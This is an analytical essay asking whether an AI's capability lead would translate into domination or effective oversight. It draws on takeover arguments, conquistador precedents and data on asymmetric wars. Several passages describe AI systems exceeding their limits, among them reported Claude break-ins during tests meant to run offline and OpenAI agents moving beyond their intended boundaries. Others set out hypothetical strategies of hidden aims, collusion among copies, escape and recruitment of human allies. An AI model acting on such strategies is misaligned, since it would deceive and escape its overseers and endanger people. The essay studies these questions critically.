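# Does overwhelming capability superiority translate into control?

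## The two assumptions and the terms they depend on

Capability superiority is a large lead in the skills and resources that usually help an actor reach its goals. Control is the lasting power to make others act, or refrain from acting, as one wants. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often infer control from capability superiority without comment, and two common assumptions depend on that inference.

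The domination assumption is that an AI system far more capable than people could easily dominate them. In an everyday comparison, a parent is stronger than a two-year-old, knows more and plans further ahead, but has only partial control over the child. The parent can pick the child up and leave a supermarket, but no advantage in strength or intelligence lets the parent make the child swallow peas at dinner.

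The oversight assumption is that more capable overseers can reliably govern weaker agents, even numerous or evasive ones. An overseer is a person, institution or AI system whose job is to keep other agents within set limits. For example, a professor supervising an exam for three hundred first-year students knows the subject better than any of them, but can still miss a student using a phone.

### Capability, power, victory and control

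Capability is what an actor can do, such as prove a theorem, break into a computer or plan a campaign. Power is capability plus resources and position. A brilliant general in a prison cell is as capable as before but has lost nearly all his power. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" is not a coherent idea once capability is separated from power. One can accept the distinction without going that far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, treats loss of control as a serious possibility, but one that requires people to deploy a system with the necessary capabilities somewhere it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm.

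Turning capability into power can be slow. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale reports the objection that developing a new weapon may require costly physical experiments as well as intelligence, and that an army must then integrate the weapon into its existing forces.

Victory means winning a particular contest at a particular moment, whereas control has to last. An army may take a capital in three weeks and still be unable to collect taxes in the next province years later. A similar distinction appears in work on AI accidents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that grades losses of control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A severe loss is "bounded" if people can soon interrupt it and "strict" if they cannot easily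 do so. An AI system that disabled a power grid for a day would have won a contest, but it might not control anything the next day.

Much of the experimental evidence about AI systems concerns capabilities and tendencies, the early steps in this chain. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help), in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses. The rating does not mean that the probability is low. They assessed each property separately and did not model how the properties might combine. A finding that a model can deceive its testers therefore does not show whether it could gather resources, use them to win a contest, or keep what it won.

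*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control without mentioning other actors, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, a schoolteacher can have control without any physical hold over the class. Control is also relative to who is asking and at what level, so a government might lose control of one city but keep control of the country.

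This sense of control is wider than control over others, which the two assumptions are about. It also covers people losing control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where the judges can no longer do their work and nobody has taken it over. So refuting the domination assumption would not be enough to show that people will stay in control of their own affairs.

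### What control demands of the other side

Control over another actor can require a great deal of cooperation from that actor, or none.

| Aim of the stronger side | What the weaker side must do | An army and a town | An overseer and AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy it | Nothing | Shell the town | Delete the agents |
| Deny it something | Nothing, if the barrier holds | Hold the only bridge | Cut off internet access |
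| Make it comply | Obey a particular demand | Have the mayor hand over the town's weapons | Have an agent report a flaw it found |
| Govern it | Go on obeying, also when unwatched | Collect taxes and keep order for ten years | Keep thousands of agents within their limits through months of work |

Destruction and denial depend mainly on what the stronger side can do. Compliance and government also depend on what the weaker side decides and on whether the stronger side can tell real obedience from pretence. Evidence about one aim therefore may not hold for another. For example, having a bomb that can flatten a city does little to help a state run the city's schools, and a state that has failed for years to pacify a province may still be able to destroy it.

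A history of failed occupations offers little reassurance about an AI system whose goals require people to be out of the way but not to obey. By the same reasoning, an overseer's ability to switch off any agent at will does not show that the agents left running do honest work.

The aims are connected, because threatening to destroy the weaker side is one way to make it comply. But the threat works only if the stronger side can find out who disobeyed and the weaker side believes that obeying will spare it.

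Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who draws a related distinction between three ways AI might disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only domination clearly requires the kind of control described in the domination assumption, so evidence that such control is difficult would have little bearing on how likely the other two are.

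### Decisive strategic advantage and asymmetric conflict

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. An actor with such an advantage could form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what counts as decisive depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since it perhaps requires safety from every later attack. An AI system that wrecked civilization and perished with it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

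Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too loose to apply and proposes that an actor has the advantage only if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. Bostrom had treated having the advantage as separate from being willing to use it. The two definitions can give different answers for the early Cold War. For some years, on Pimpale's account, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. The idea never got past a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower balked at the expected number of dead. Because the political will was missing, the United States did not have the advantage in Pimpale's sense, though one could argue about whether it did in Bostrom's.

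Including the will makes the term easier to apply to real governments, but it mixes what an actor can do with a forecast of what it will choose. The other change matters more here, because stopping rivals from developing technology is a form of denial and does not yet give an actor control over them. Pimpale argues that such an actor would eventually dominate. That may be right, but the claim is itself a step from superiority to control and needs its own support.

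An asymmetric conflict is one in which one side has far more material power. In the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft's data, the stronger side has at least ten times as much, or five times as much after he halves its power. Such wars are the largest body of evidence on what superiority achieves, and the stronger side has lost many of them. But its advantage was in armies, weapons and wealth. Both sides had human intelligence, so these wars are only indirect evidence of what happens when one side can also outthink the other.

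### Control and oversight

"Control" has a second, more technical meaning in writing on AI safety. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight, which regulations often treat as the same thing. The paper defines control as operational measures taken before or during an action to prevent failure, such as running a system in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Oversight takes place afterwards, as in a review of last week's logs, or at the level of policy and governance. Its purpose is to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. The paper uses "supervision" for control and oversight together.

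Whether an arrangement counts as control or oversight depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated factory line with a human inspector at the end. The arrangement is control if the inspector is part of the line, because bad products never leave it, and oversight if the inspector is a separate system. They accept either description as long as managers state which one they mean and what it is supposed to achieve.

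Control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge in real time. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but engineers can specify the situations that matter beforehand. Nobody can do this for an agent that takes on open-ended work. Oversight requires the ability to detect failures, and it can repair them only if the harm is reversible. A bank can cancel a fraudulent transfer the next morning, but many harms can't be undone. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm also requires control, because detecting a problem is of little use if nobody can stop it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that after-the-fact methods alone cannot prevent loss of control of AI systems. They are also wary of a "human in the loop" who only approves what the machine has already decided.

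In this technical sense, control is a set of methods meant to give power over the agents. The methods do not always achieve this, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's own agents moved beyond their intended boundaries despite existing controls.

An overseer's position, including its access to information, matters as much as its skill. When METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's claims about the risk from its models in October 2026, it worked only from the company's internal risk report, and more expertise could not have overcome that limit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing.

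A system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, since safety measures might contain an unaligned system. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, disagree that it is sufficient. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), they write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. If a system always did what its developers intended, they would get the results they wanted, but they might still be unable to check those results or to change course by their own judgment.

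### AI as the stronger side and as the weaker side

By late 2026 these questions have become practical. AI models act as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little guidance, alone or in large teams, and both people and other models supervise them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to run offline. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude itself reviewed because no human staff could have read that many. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging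 multiagent systems* (2026) adds that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed will be enough, and that contacts between agents could come to outnumber those involving people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with the first threshold depending on whether people can still monitor what models do.

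The domination assumption treats AI as the stronger side and humanity as the weaker, while the oversight assumption treats AI agents as the weaker side and their supervisor, human or machine, as the stronger. The same evidence can therefore count against both. If small rebel forces often outlast great powers, people might be hard for a superior AI system to rule, and a mass of lesser agents might be hard for a superior overseer to govern for similar reasons. Anyone who finds guerrilla wars reassuring about AI takeover should therefore be more worried about supervising a million agents.

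How far a war's lessons apply to AI agents has to be judged case by case. People number in the billions, have bodies and hold territory, whereas an AI agent usually runs on computers owned by someone else, who can inspect, copy, retrain or delete it. Rebels also fight because they have a great deal to lose, and it is unclear whether anything similar is true of an AI agent.

The oversight assumption can fail without any very capable AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) expresses the general problem as a "capability–control gap", G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The formula is only schematic, as the paper acknowledges, because the two quantities have no common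 unit. Nor does a widening gap by itself prove that control is inadequate. More usefully, the paper points out that fairly limited systems can be difficult to control if there are enough of them, or if they feed into important decisions. Chin and colleagues explain that a controller has to repeatedly sense what is happening, decide and intervene, and needs enough capacity to deal with everything that might interfere. Too many small disturbances at once can overwhelm it, even if it could easily handle any one of them.

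An AI system can also come to control the people who were supposed to control it. Anthony Aguirre calls this "control inversion", a term that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes in its survey of the literature. Agents that evade an overseer have escaped its control, but to invert that control they would have to get the overseer to keep doing what they want. They would then face the same difficulties as any other actor that tries to turn an advantage into obedience.

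## The case that a large enough lead is decisive

Several writers hold that these difficulties would not save humanity if the AI's lead were large enough. Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence*. He argues that humanity's future would depend on a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, just as the future of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no smarter than people could win through numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, are the most confident. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a chapter called "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, explains why they think trying to counter or contain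 a superintelligence is so risky.

Karnofsky sets aside whether AI would want to attack and asks readers to suppose that people have built AI systems that work together to overthrow them. By "defeat" he means that these systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Only enslavement requires people to obey, and the arguments mostly concern killing and containment.

### From better decisions to victory

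The argument uses "intelligence" in a wide sense. AISafety.info, an introductory website, counts any trait that helps make effective decisions, so charm and patience qualify as well as skill at puzzles. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by two functions, predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares the word to "engine", which covers both a rocket motor and a hamster's muscles because each turns energy into motion. An AI with what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers" could, in Karnofsky's summary, improve its own design, break into software around the world, manipulate people, earn large sums of money, out-plan its opponents and invent weapons that are cheap and quick to build.

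This broad definition, which counts everything that makes decisions effective as intelligence, answers the common objection that brilliant people are often bad at getting their way. Under it, a physicist who loses every office dispute lacks intelligence in that area. But the definition also assumes part of the conclusion, since a superintelligence then makes better decisions by definition. It remains open whether any real system will have all of these abilities. A model could be superb at mathematics and poor at judging whom to trust. Even excellent decisions can fail if the starting position is bad enough.

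An amateur playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can predict who will win but not which moves Carlsen will make, because anyone who could reliably predict his moves would play as well as he does. Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome an "easy call" and the details "hard calls", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). On this view, people's failure to name a superior AI's winning strategy is no evidence that it lacks one.

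In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) reports that they expect humanity to fare against a superintelligence as a cavalry regiment of 1825 would against a modern army. The cavalry would certainly lose, mainly because the modern army has better equipment. Officers in 1825 were probably about as intelligent as officers today, but they lacked two centuries of science and industry. The comparison therefore assumes that a superintelligence could get through a comparable amount of development before anyone stopped it.

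Kraus doubts that this would be quick. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would use simulations, learn more from existing data, and design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that such methods could speed up research a great deal, but not that they would make the hardest inventions easy, especially for a system only moderately beyond human ability.

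Physics also limits how surprising new technology can be. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives the example of energy, where the constraints are so well understood that a superintelligence would probably build something people had at least considered. Pimpale expects the first dangerous technologies from AI to be ones that people already foresee for the next 20 to 50 years, since those are easiest to reach. He points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before they existed. But people can still be surprised by when and how someone uses a known technology. The attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded in 1941 even though people already knew that aircraft could sink ships.

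An AI might also choose when the conflict starts. Karnofsky compares hostile AI systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated and hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to act together. Until then the systems do useful work, so people build more of them and put them in charge of more things. Some get caught misbehaving, but not badly enough for the world to give up AI. He adds that warning signs may not help much, because revolts can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. Bostrom's scenario also begins in secret and ends with a phase of open action. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, says the AI might begin this phase by killing people to remove opposition.

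This part of the argument is hard to test, because patient hostile systems and harmless ones would behave alike until the attack. It also requires every AI system to hide its aims and none to give the others away, even though people can copy them, question them and examine their internal workings for as long as they like. Bostrom himself notes in *Superintelligence* that people have the advantage of the first move, because they build the system and set its starting conditions.

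Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story about an AI called Sable, which gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and eventually takes over the world. Kraus replies that each obstacle in the story is also a place where people could stop a real Sable, for instance by tightening security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or by using cheap, fast models to check other models' outputs and messages for signs of scheming. He also finds it implausible that the team that built Sable does no real safety testing when Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

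### Winning by numbers

Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, but copying an AI system takes minutes. The copies can work around the clock, and they might also think much faster than people because computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares believe for these reasons that even an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity.

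In 2022, Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an advanced AI system could be run. He assumed that around 2036 someone would train a single system able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. He took his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate the computing needed to train and run such a system. Computing is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

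- Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
- Dividing one by the other gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to create the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regards this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

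The result depends entirely on the ratio of training compute to running compute. Karnofsky set the running compute at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. He notes that her central assumptions, which put such AI later, would give even more copies. But a system that needed the same compute to run and only 10^26 FLOP to train would yield about 32,000 copies for a year, which is the staff of a large company rather than the population of a country. The estimate is better read as an amount of work than as a head count, because the number of copies running at any moment depends on the hardware available.

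Karnofsky thinks the copies would find a way to turn their numbers into power in the world, even if people tried to switch off their servers. They could win over human allies by payment, deception, threats or honest promises, and the allies could rent property and servers in their own names. Or the copies could make a company's machines appear to be doing normal work while using them for something else. Once they had a place safe from shutdown, they could build up money, equipment and support until attacking them became as unattractive as attacking a small, well-armed country is today. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilization through the internet alone. He thinks most readers would find that alarming, even though the attackers could not touch anything on Earth.

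Running only a few AI systems would not necessarily be safer. Karnofsky cites Carl Shulman's comparison of this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark, because if most of the world's computers were not running advanced AI, a single escaped copy would have a lot of hardware to spread to. The comparison holds only if the copy can get access to that hardware and keep it without anyone noticing.

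The calculation depends on the copies acting as one side. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, and their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among the owners doesn't help if the AI systems cooperate against people, because then only the totals on each side matter. That is true, but he assumes the cooperation that the objection questions. Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence appeared, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them working to stop any single system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares think people won't be able to steer those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side. Kraus suggests that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. If even a quarter of the copies reported what the others were planning, the 300 million would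 be a much smaller threat.

### Chimpanzees and grandmasters

AISafety.info argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and would win even if all the world's chimpanzees united and were as numerous as people. The comparison shows that physical strength is no protection against a much more intelligent species, and that the weaker side can lose control of its future without a war. AI Frontiers, recounting the book's argument, notes that people mostly bear orangutans no ill will but destroy their forests because they want the land.

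A person alone in a forest without tools has little power over a group of chimpanzees. Human dominance depends on language, cooperation and equipment that many generations built up. An AI would not have to repeat that history, since it would learn from what people have written and could use their machines. But it would start out in a world that people already run. Chimpanzees did not design humans and cannot read their plans, discuss the threat or offer them a deal. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore assumes that the gap between a superintelligence and people would be as wide as the gap between people and chimpanzees, and would matter in the same way.

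People can cage wild chimpanzees, kill them or clear their habitat, but nobody has made a wild troop follow a set of rules. The analogy therefore supports the domination assumption much better as a claim about the power to remove or confine others than as a claim about the power to make them obey.

The grandmaster analogy has better data behind it. The chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3700 on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* calculates that this gap puts the odds at about 100 to 1 in Stockfish's favour. The post also shows that Stockfish misjudges some positions that people read easily, so it wins without understanding chess better than people in every situation. An AI with some obvious weaknesses could similarly win a larger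 conflict, so finding a few things that AI does badly is not very reassuring.

Chess is an unusually fair contest, though. Both sides start with the same pieces, see the whole board and accept the same rules, and neither can bring in more pieces or switch the other off. Results can change when the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. AISafety.info adds that its argument applies only where there are many possible strategies, which leaves room for surprisingly good ones. At noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. The real world is complex enough to reward better planning, but its complexity also brings accidents and hidden facts that can ruin the better plan.

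Yudkowsky and Soares extend their confidence in Stockfish to an AI at the level of a human genius. The chess analogy gives little support here, because Stockfish is a safe bet due to its lead of about 800 rating points over the best human player, and a genius-level AI would by definition have no such lead over human geniuses. The prediction would have to depend on speed, copying and coordination instead, which makes it much closer to Karnofsky's argument.

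### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Tiny forces have sometimes won even when both sides were human. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three such campaigns from the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo stresses that he is not a historian, and he uses "success" to mean only that the conquerors achieved their goals.

| Campaign | Dates | The conqueror's own force | Opponents |
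|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés in Mexico | 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec Empire, several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro in Peru | From 1532; Spanish dominance complete by 1572 | 168 soldiers | The Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec |
| Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Port cities and much wealthier empires |

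Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 and marched on Tenochtitlán, a capital of more than 200,000 people, fighting some local groups and allying with others. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for a time. When a Spanish governor arrived with a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took in the survivors. An uprising drove him from the capital in 1520 with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors to fight an Aztec force of 80,000 to 300,000.

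Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war. He promised the emperor peace, then ambushed his retinue, took him prisoner and gave orders to the empire through him. The Spanish later ruled through other puppets, chiefly Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

Afonso had the narrower aim of seizing the Indian Ocean's strategic ports for Portugal so that nobody else could trade there. According to Kokotajlo, he had done this by 1513, although his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder in several battles.

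Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to a moderate lead in technology combined with a lead in strategic and diplomatic cunning. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, would have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the Spanish and Portuguese had practice, since Portugal had been taking ports along the African coast for about a century and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. He concludes that a small AI could take over in mildly favourable circumstances without any "god-like" technology. It might work through people, advising one human faction until the AI advisers became the real rulers.

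Readers objected that disease was a major reason the Spanish won in Mexico and Peru, and Kokotajlo names Matthew Barnett among them. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war. In Peru an epidemic, usually identified as smallpox, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war was a fight over the succession. In most of Africa, disease worked against the Europeans, and they did not conquer the interior until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three history books.

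His chronology gives him some support. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage before smallpox reached the Aztecs, and plague played no part in Afonso's campaigns. Even after losing nine people in ten, the Aztecs and Incas would have far outnumbered the Spanish. But an epidemic also kills commanders, disrupts the harvest and starts quarrels over who is in charge, all of which make a state much easier for outsiders to split. So the disease caveat still seems reasonable for Peru and, to a lesser extent, for Mexico.

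Local allies complicate the story further. In the discussion published with his later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. Another participant pointed out that the region's peoples were already hostile to each other and looked for allies against the strongest local power. The people of Tlaxcala, a city that joined Cortés, may have seen the Spanish as useful auxiliaries in a war against an old enemy.

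Kokotajlo answers that recruiting allies is itself a skill, which an AI might have. In the talk he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which an actor persuades people to obey it, wins a battle, gains more allies and then takes on the next rival. Such an actor never has to be stronger than everyone else at once. This reply has some merit, because the Spanish ended up ruling their allies as well as their enemies, in breach of the treaties they had signed. But the Spanish were divided too. Kokotajlo himself asks why no local ruler played their factions off against each other, and answers that cunning was part of the reason but that it was "mostly other things".

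The size of the technological lead also matters. Horses, steel and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, and Daniel Filan suggested at the talk that armour which enemy weapons can't pierce is close to a god-like power. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards switched to Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped out the Spaniards several times. If Filan is right, Mexico and Peru are evidence of what a large lead can do, but not much evidence of what a slightly superior AI could do. Afonso's technological lead was clearly smaller, but he set out to take ports rather than whole empires.

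The precedents still show that an actor can conquer without starting with more resources than everyone else combined. But if the conquerors' lead was as modest as Kokotajlo believes, its size cannot have decided these wars, and the divisions among their opponents must have mattered a great deal. Victory also came much sooner than control. The Spanish did not fully dominate Peru until forty years after Pizarro arrived, and in the meantime they relied on puppet rulers and fought repeated rebellions, as well as a civil war among themselves.

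### How much of a lead is enough

Bostrom thinks an actor with no opponents would need surprisingly little intelligence to take over much of the accessible universe. His "wise singleton sustainability threshold" is the set of capabilities that would be enough for such an actor, provided it was patient, internally coordinated and careful about risks to its own survival. According to *Superintelligence 8*, humanity is already intelligent enough but lacks the unity. On this account, the hard part of gaining a decisive strategic advantage is overcoming the opposition, and human-level ability would be enough afterwards.

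Pimpale's narrower test is whether an actor has the ability and the will to halt its rivals' development. Between nuclear powers, passing this test means defeating deterrence. The threat of retaliation deters a first strike only if the victim's leaders are able and willing to strike back, their weapons would survive the attack, and the attacker cares about the damage they would do. A decisive capability has to remove at least one of these conditions. Pimpale notes that terrorists and some dictators may not care about their own people's lives. An AI system might be similarly hard to deter, though it would have computers and a power supply to lose.

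Because the test includes political will, a weapon can be decisive for one actor and useless to another. A terrorist group might accept a weapon that killed nearly everyone, but a democratic government could not use it. Bostrom argues that AI systems would be less inhibited than governments. People are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his view that many such restraints would not apply to an artificial system. If so, the caution that kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union in the early Cold War is weak evidence of what an AI in that position would do.

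The lead also has to last long enough for someone to use it. Pimpale explains that many writers in the early 2010s expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, which would have left the first such system decades ahead of everything else. He thinks the methods behind today's language models point to a rise over months or years. Several projects could then advance together, secrets could leak, and rivals who feared being left behind could sabotage the leader before it was ready. These possibilities make a decisive advantage less likely. Kokotajlo thinks it could still happen, because one AI might take over by being somewhat better than the others, much as the conquistadors were somewhat better than their opponents.

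The possible routes to such an advantage include military force, biological and cyber attack, control of industry, and manipulation of people. Pimpale divides the means into public and covert capabilities. A public capability, such as nuclear weapons, still works when everyone knows about it, so its owner may be able to make others back down without using it. Usually only states can hold one. A covert capability works only while it stays secret. Pimpale's example is a swarm of drones that an AI company hides from the government. He expects covert capabilities to do more harm, because their owner has to use them to benefit from them.

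An AI system that people could still switch off would have to rely on covert capabilities, at least at first. It might use these to disable or kill its opponents, but it could not use them to back up an order without revealing that it had them.

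## The case that superior strength often fails to win

Kokotajlo chose Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover because they succeeded. Measuring how often superiority wins requires a list of wars that weren't chosen for their outcome. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) uses the Correlates of War, a standard data set on wars since the early nineteenth century. Ivan Arreguín-Toft extended the results in a 2005 book of the same name. He found that the stronger side usually won, but less often over time, and that it won slightly under half of these wars between 1950 and 1999.

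### How often the stronger side wins

Arreguín-Toft measures power by multiplying a country's population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He halves the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere, and then applies his fivefold threshold. He includes only wars that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year on average, and leaves out the few in which the sides became much more equal during the fighting.

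In 1965, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. If each country's power is its population multiplied by its troops, the United States was about 50 times as powerful by this measure, even after its total is halved.

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
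| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

From 1800 to 2003, the stronger side won 71.5% of 200 wars. At least until 1950, someone who knew only which side was stronger should have bet on that side.

The measure tends to exaggerate superiority because it multiplies population by troops. A country with a little over three times its opponent's population and troops counts as ten times as powerful. The measure also ignores weapons, wealth and skill. It treats Japan as the weaker side in its victory over Russia in 1904–05, and Israel as the weaker side in the Six-Day War of 1967, although both arguably had the better forces. Wars like these, in which a more capable side beat a larger one, if anything support the domination assumption.

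### Mack's explanation: unequal stakes

The best-known explanation of why strong states lose comes from Andrew Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, an article he wrote as the Vietnam War was ending. He argues that the imbalance of power itself produces the weakness:

1. A weak opponent cannot invade a great power, so the great power's survival is not at stake. The weak side faces occupation and is fighting for its existence.
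2. The war is therefore total for one side and limited for the other. In a limited war, fighting does not automatically come before other goals, and the generals have to compete for money and troops with everyone else who wants something from the state.
3. As deaths and taxes rise with no end in sight, more people ask what the war is for. Soldiers become less willing to risk their lives, and critics find it easier to attack the army's methods as immoral.
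4. The quarrel at home becomes one of the war's costs. Eventually the government withdraws, even if its army could have gone on fighting.

The weak side can win by surviving and making the war harder for the strong side to sustain, even if it never defeats the strong side's army. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, but by 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and was losing. The final defeat, at Dien Bien Phu, involved only 3% of the French forces in Indochina, yet it left the government politically unable to send more. In Algeria, the French army broke the rebels' network in the capital in 1957, partly through torture. The torture helped turn people in France against the war, and France gave up Algeria in 1962.

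Mack also describes a dilemma he takes from Mao Zedong. An occupying army that spreads out to hold territory is open to attack everywhere, but if it concentrates its troops, it leaves other areas unguarded. Sending more troops solves this dilemma but worsens the problem at home.

Mack thinks dictatorships face less of this pressure but still face some, because members of a ruling elite also compete for resources. His example is Portugal, whose rulers disagreed about the wars they were fighting to keep their African colonies. Soon after he finished the article, a coup in Lisbon brought in a government willing to give up the colonies.

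Mack expected a different result where the stronger side had more at stake. Soviet leaders feared that losing Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968 would open a gap in their defences and spread dangerous ideas to their other satellites, and they quickly crushed resistance in both countries. Mack also thought that white settlers in Africa would be harder to beat than the far more powerful empires behind them, because the settlers could not go home and forget about the war.

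Arreguín-Toft has three objections to this theory:

- **Power is a poor guide to how much a state cares.** Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in 1899 because it believed that the route to India, and so the whole empire, depended on southern Africa. American leaders came to see their credibility as at stake in Vietnam.
- **The theory does not explain why some unequal wars end within weeks and others last for years.** Political pressure takes time to build up, so a quick victory gives it no chance to work.
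- **It does not explain the trend.** If a large gap in power causes the strong side to lose interest, it should have done so in 1850 as much as in 1960.

The last objection is a little unfair. Mack points out that the opponents of European armies in the nineteenth century often met them in open battle and lost quickly, whereas later rebels refused to fight that way. So he did explain the change, but he took the rebels' survival as given and concentrated on the stronger side's domestic politics.

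### Direct and indirect approaches

Arreguín-Toft's own theory is about how the weak side survives long enough. He sorts strategies into direct approaches, which attack the opponent's capacity to fight, mainly by destroying its armed forces, and indirect approaches, which attack its will to fight.

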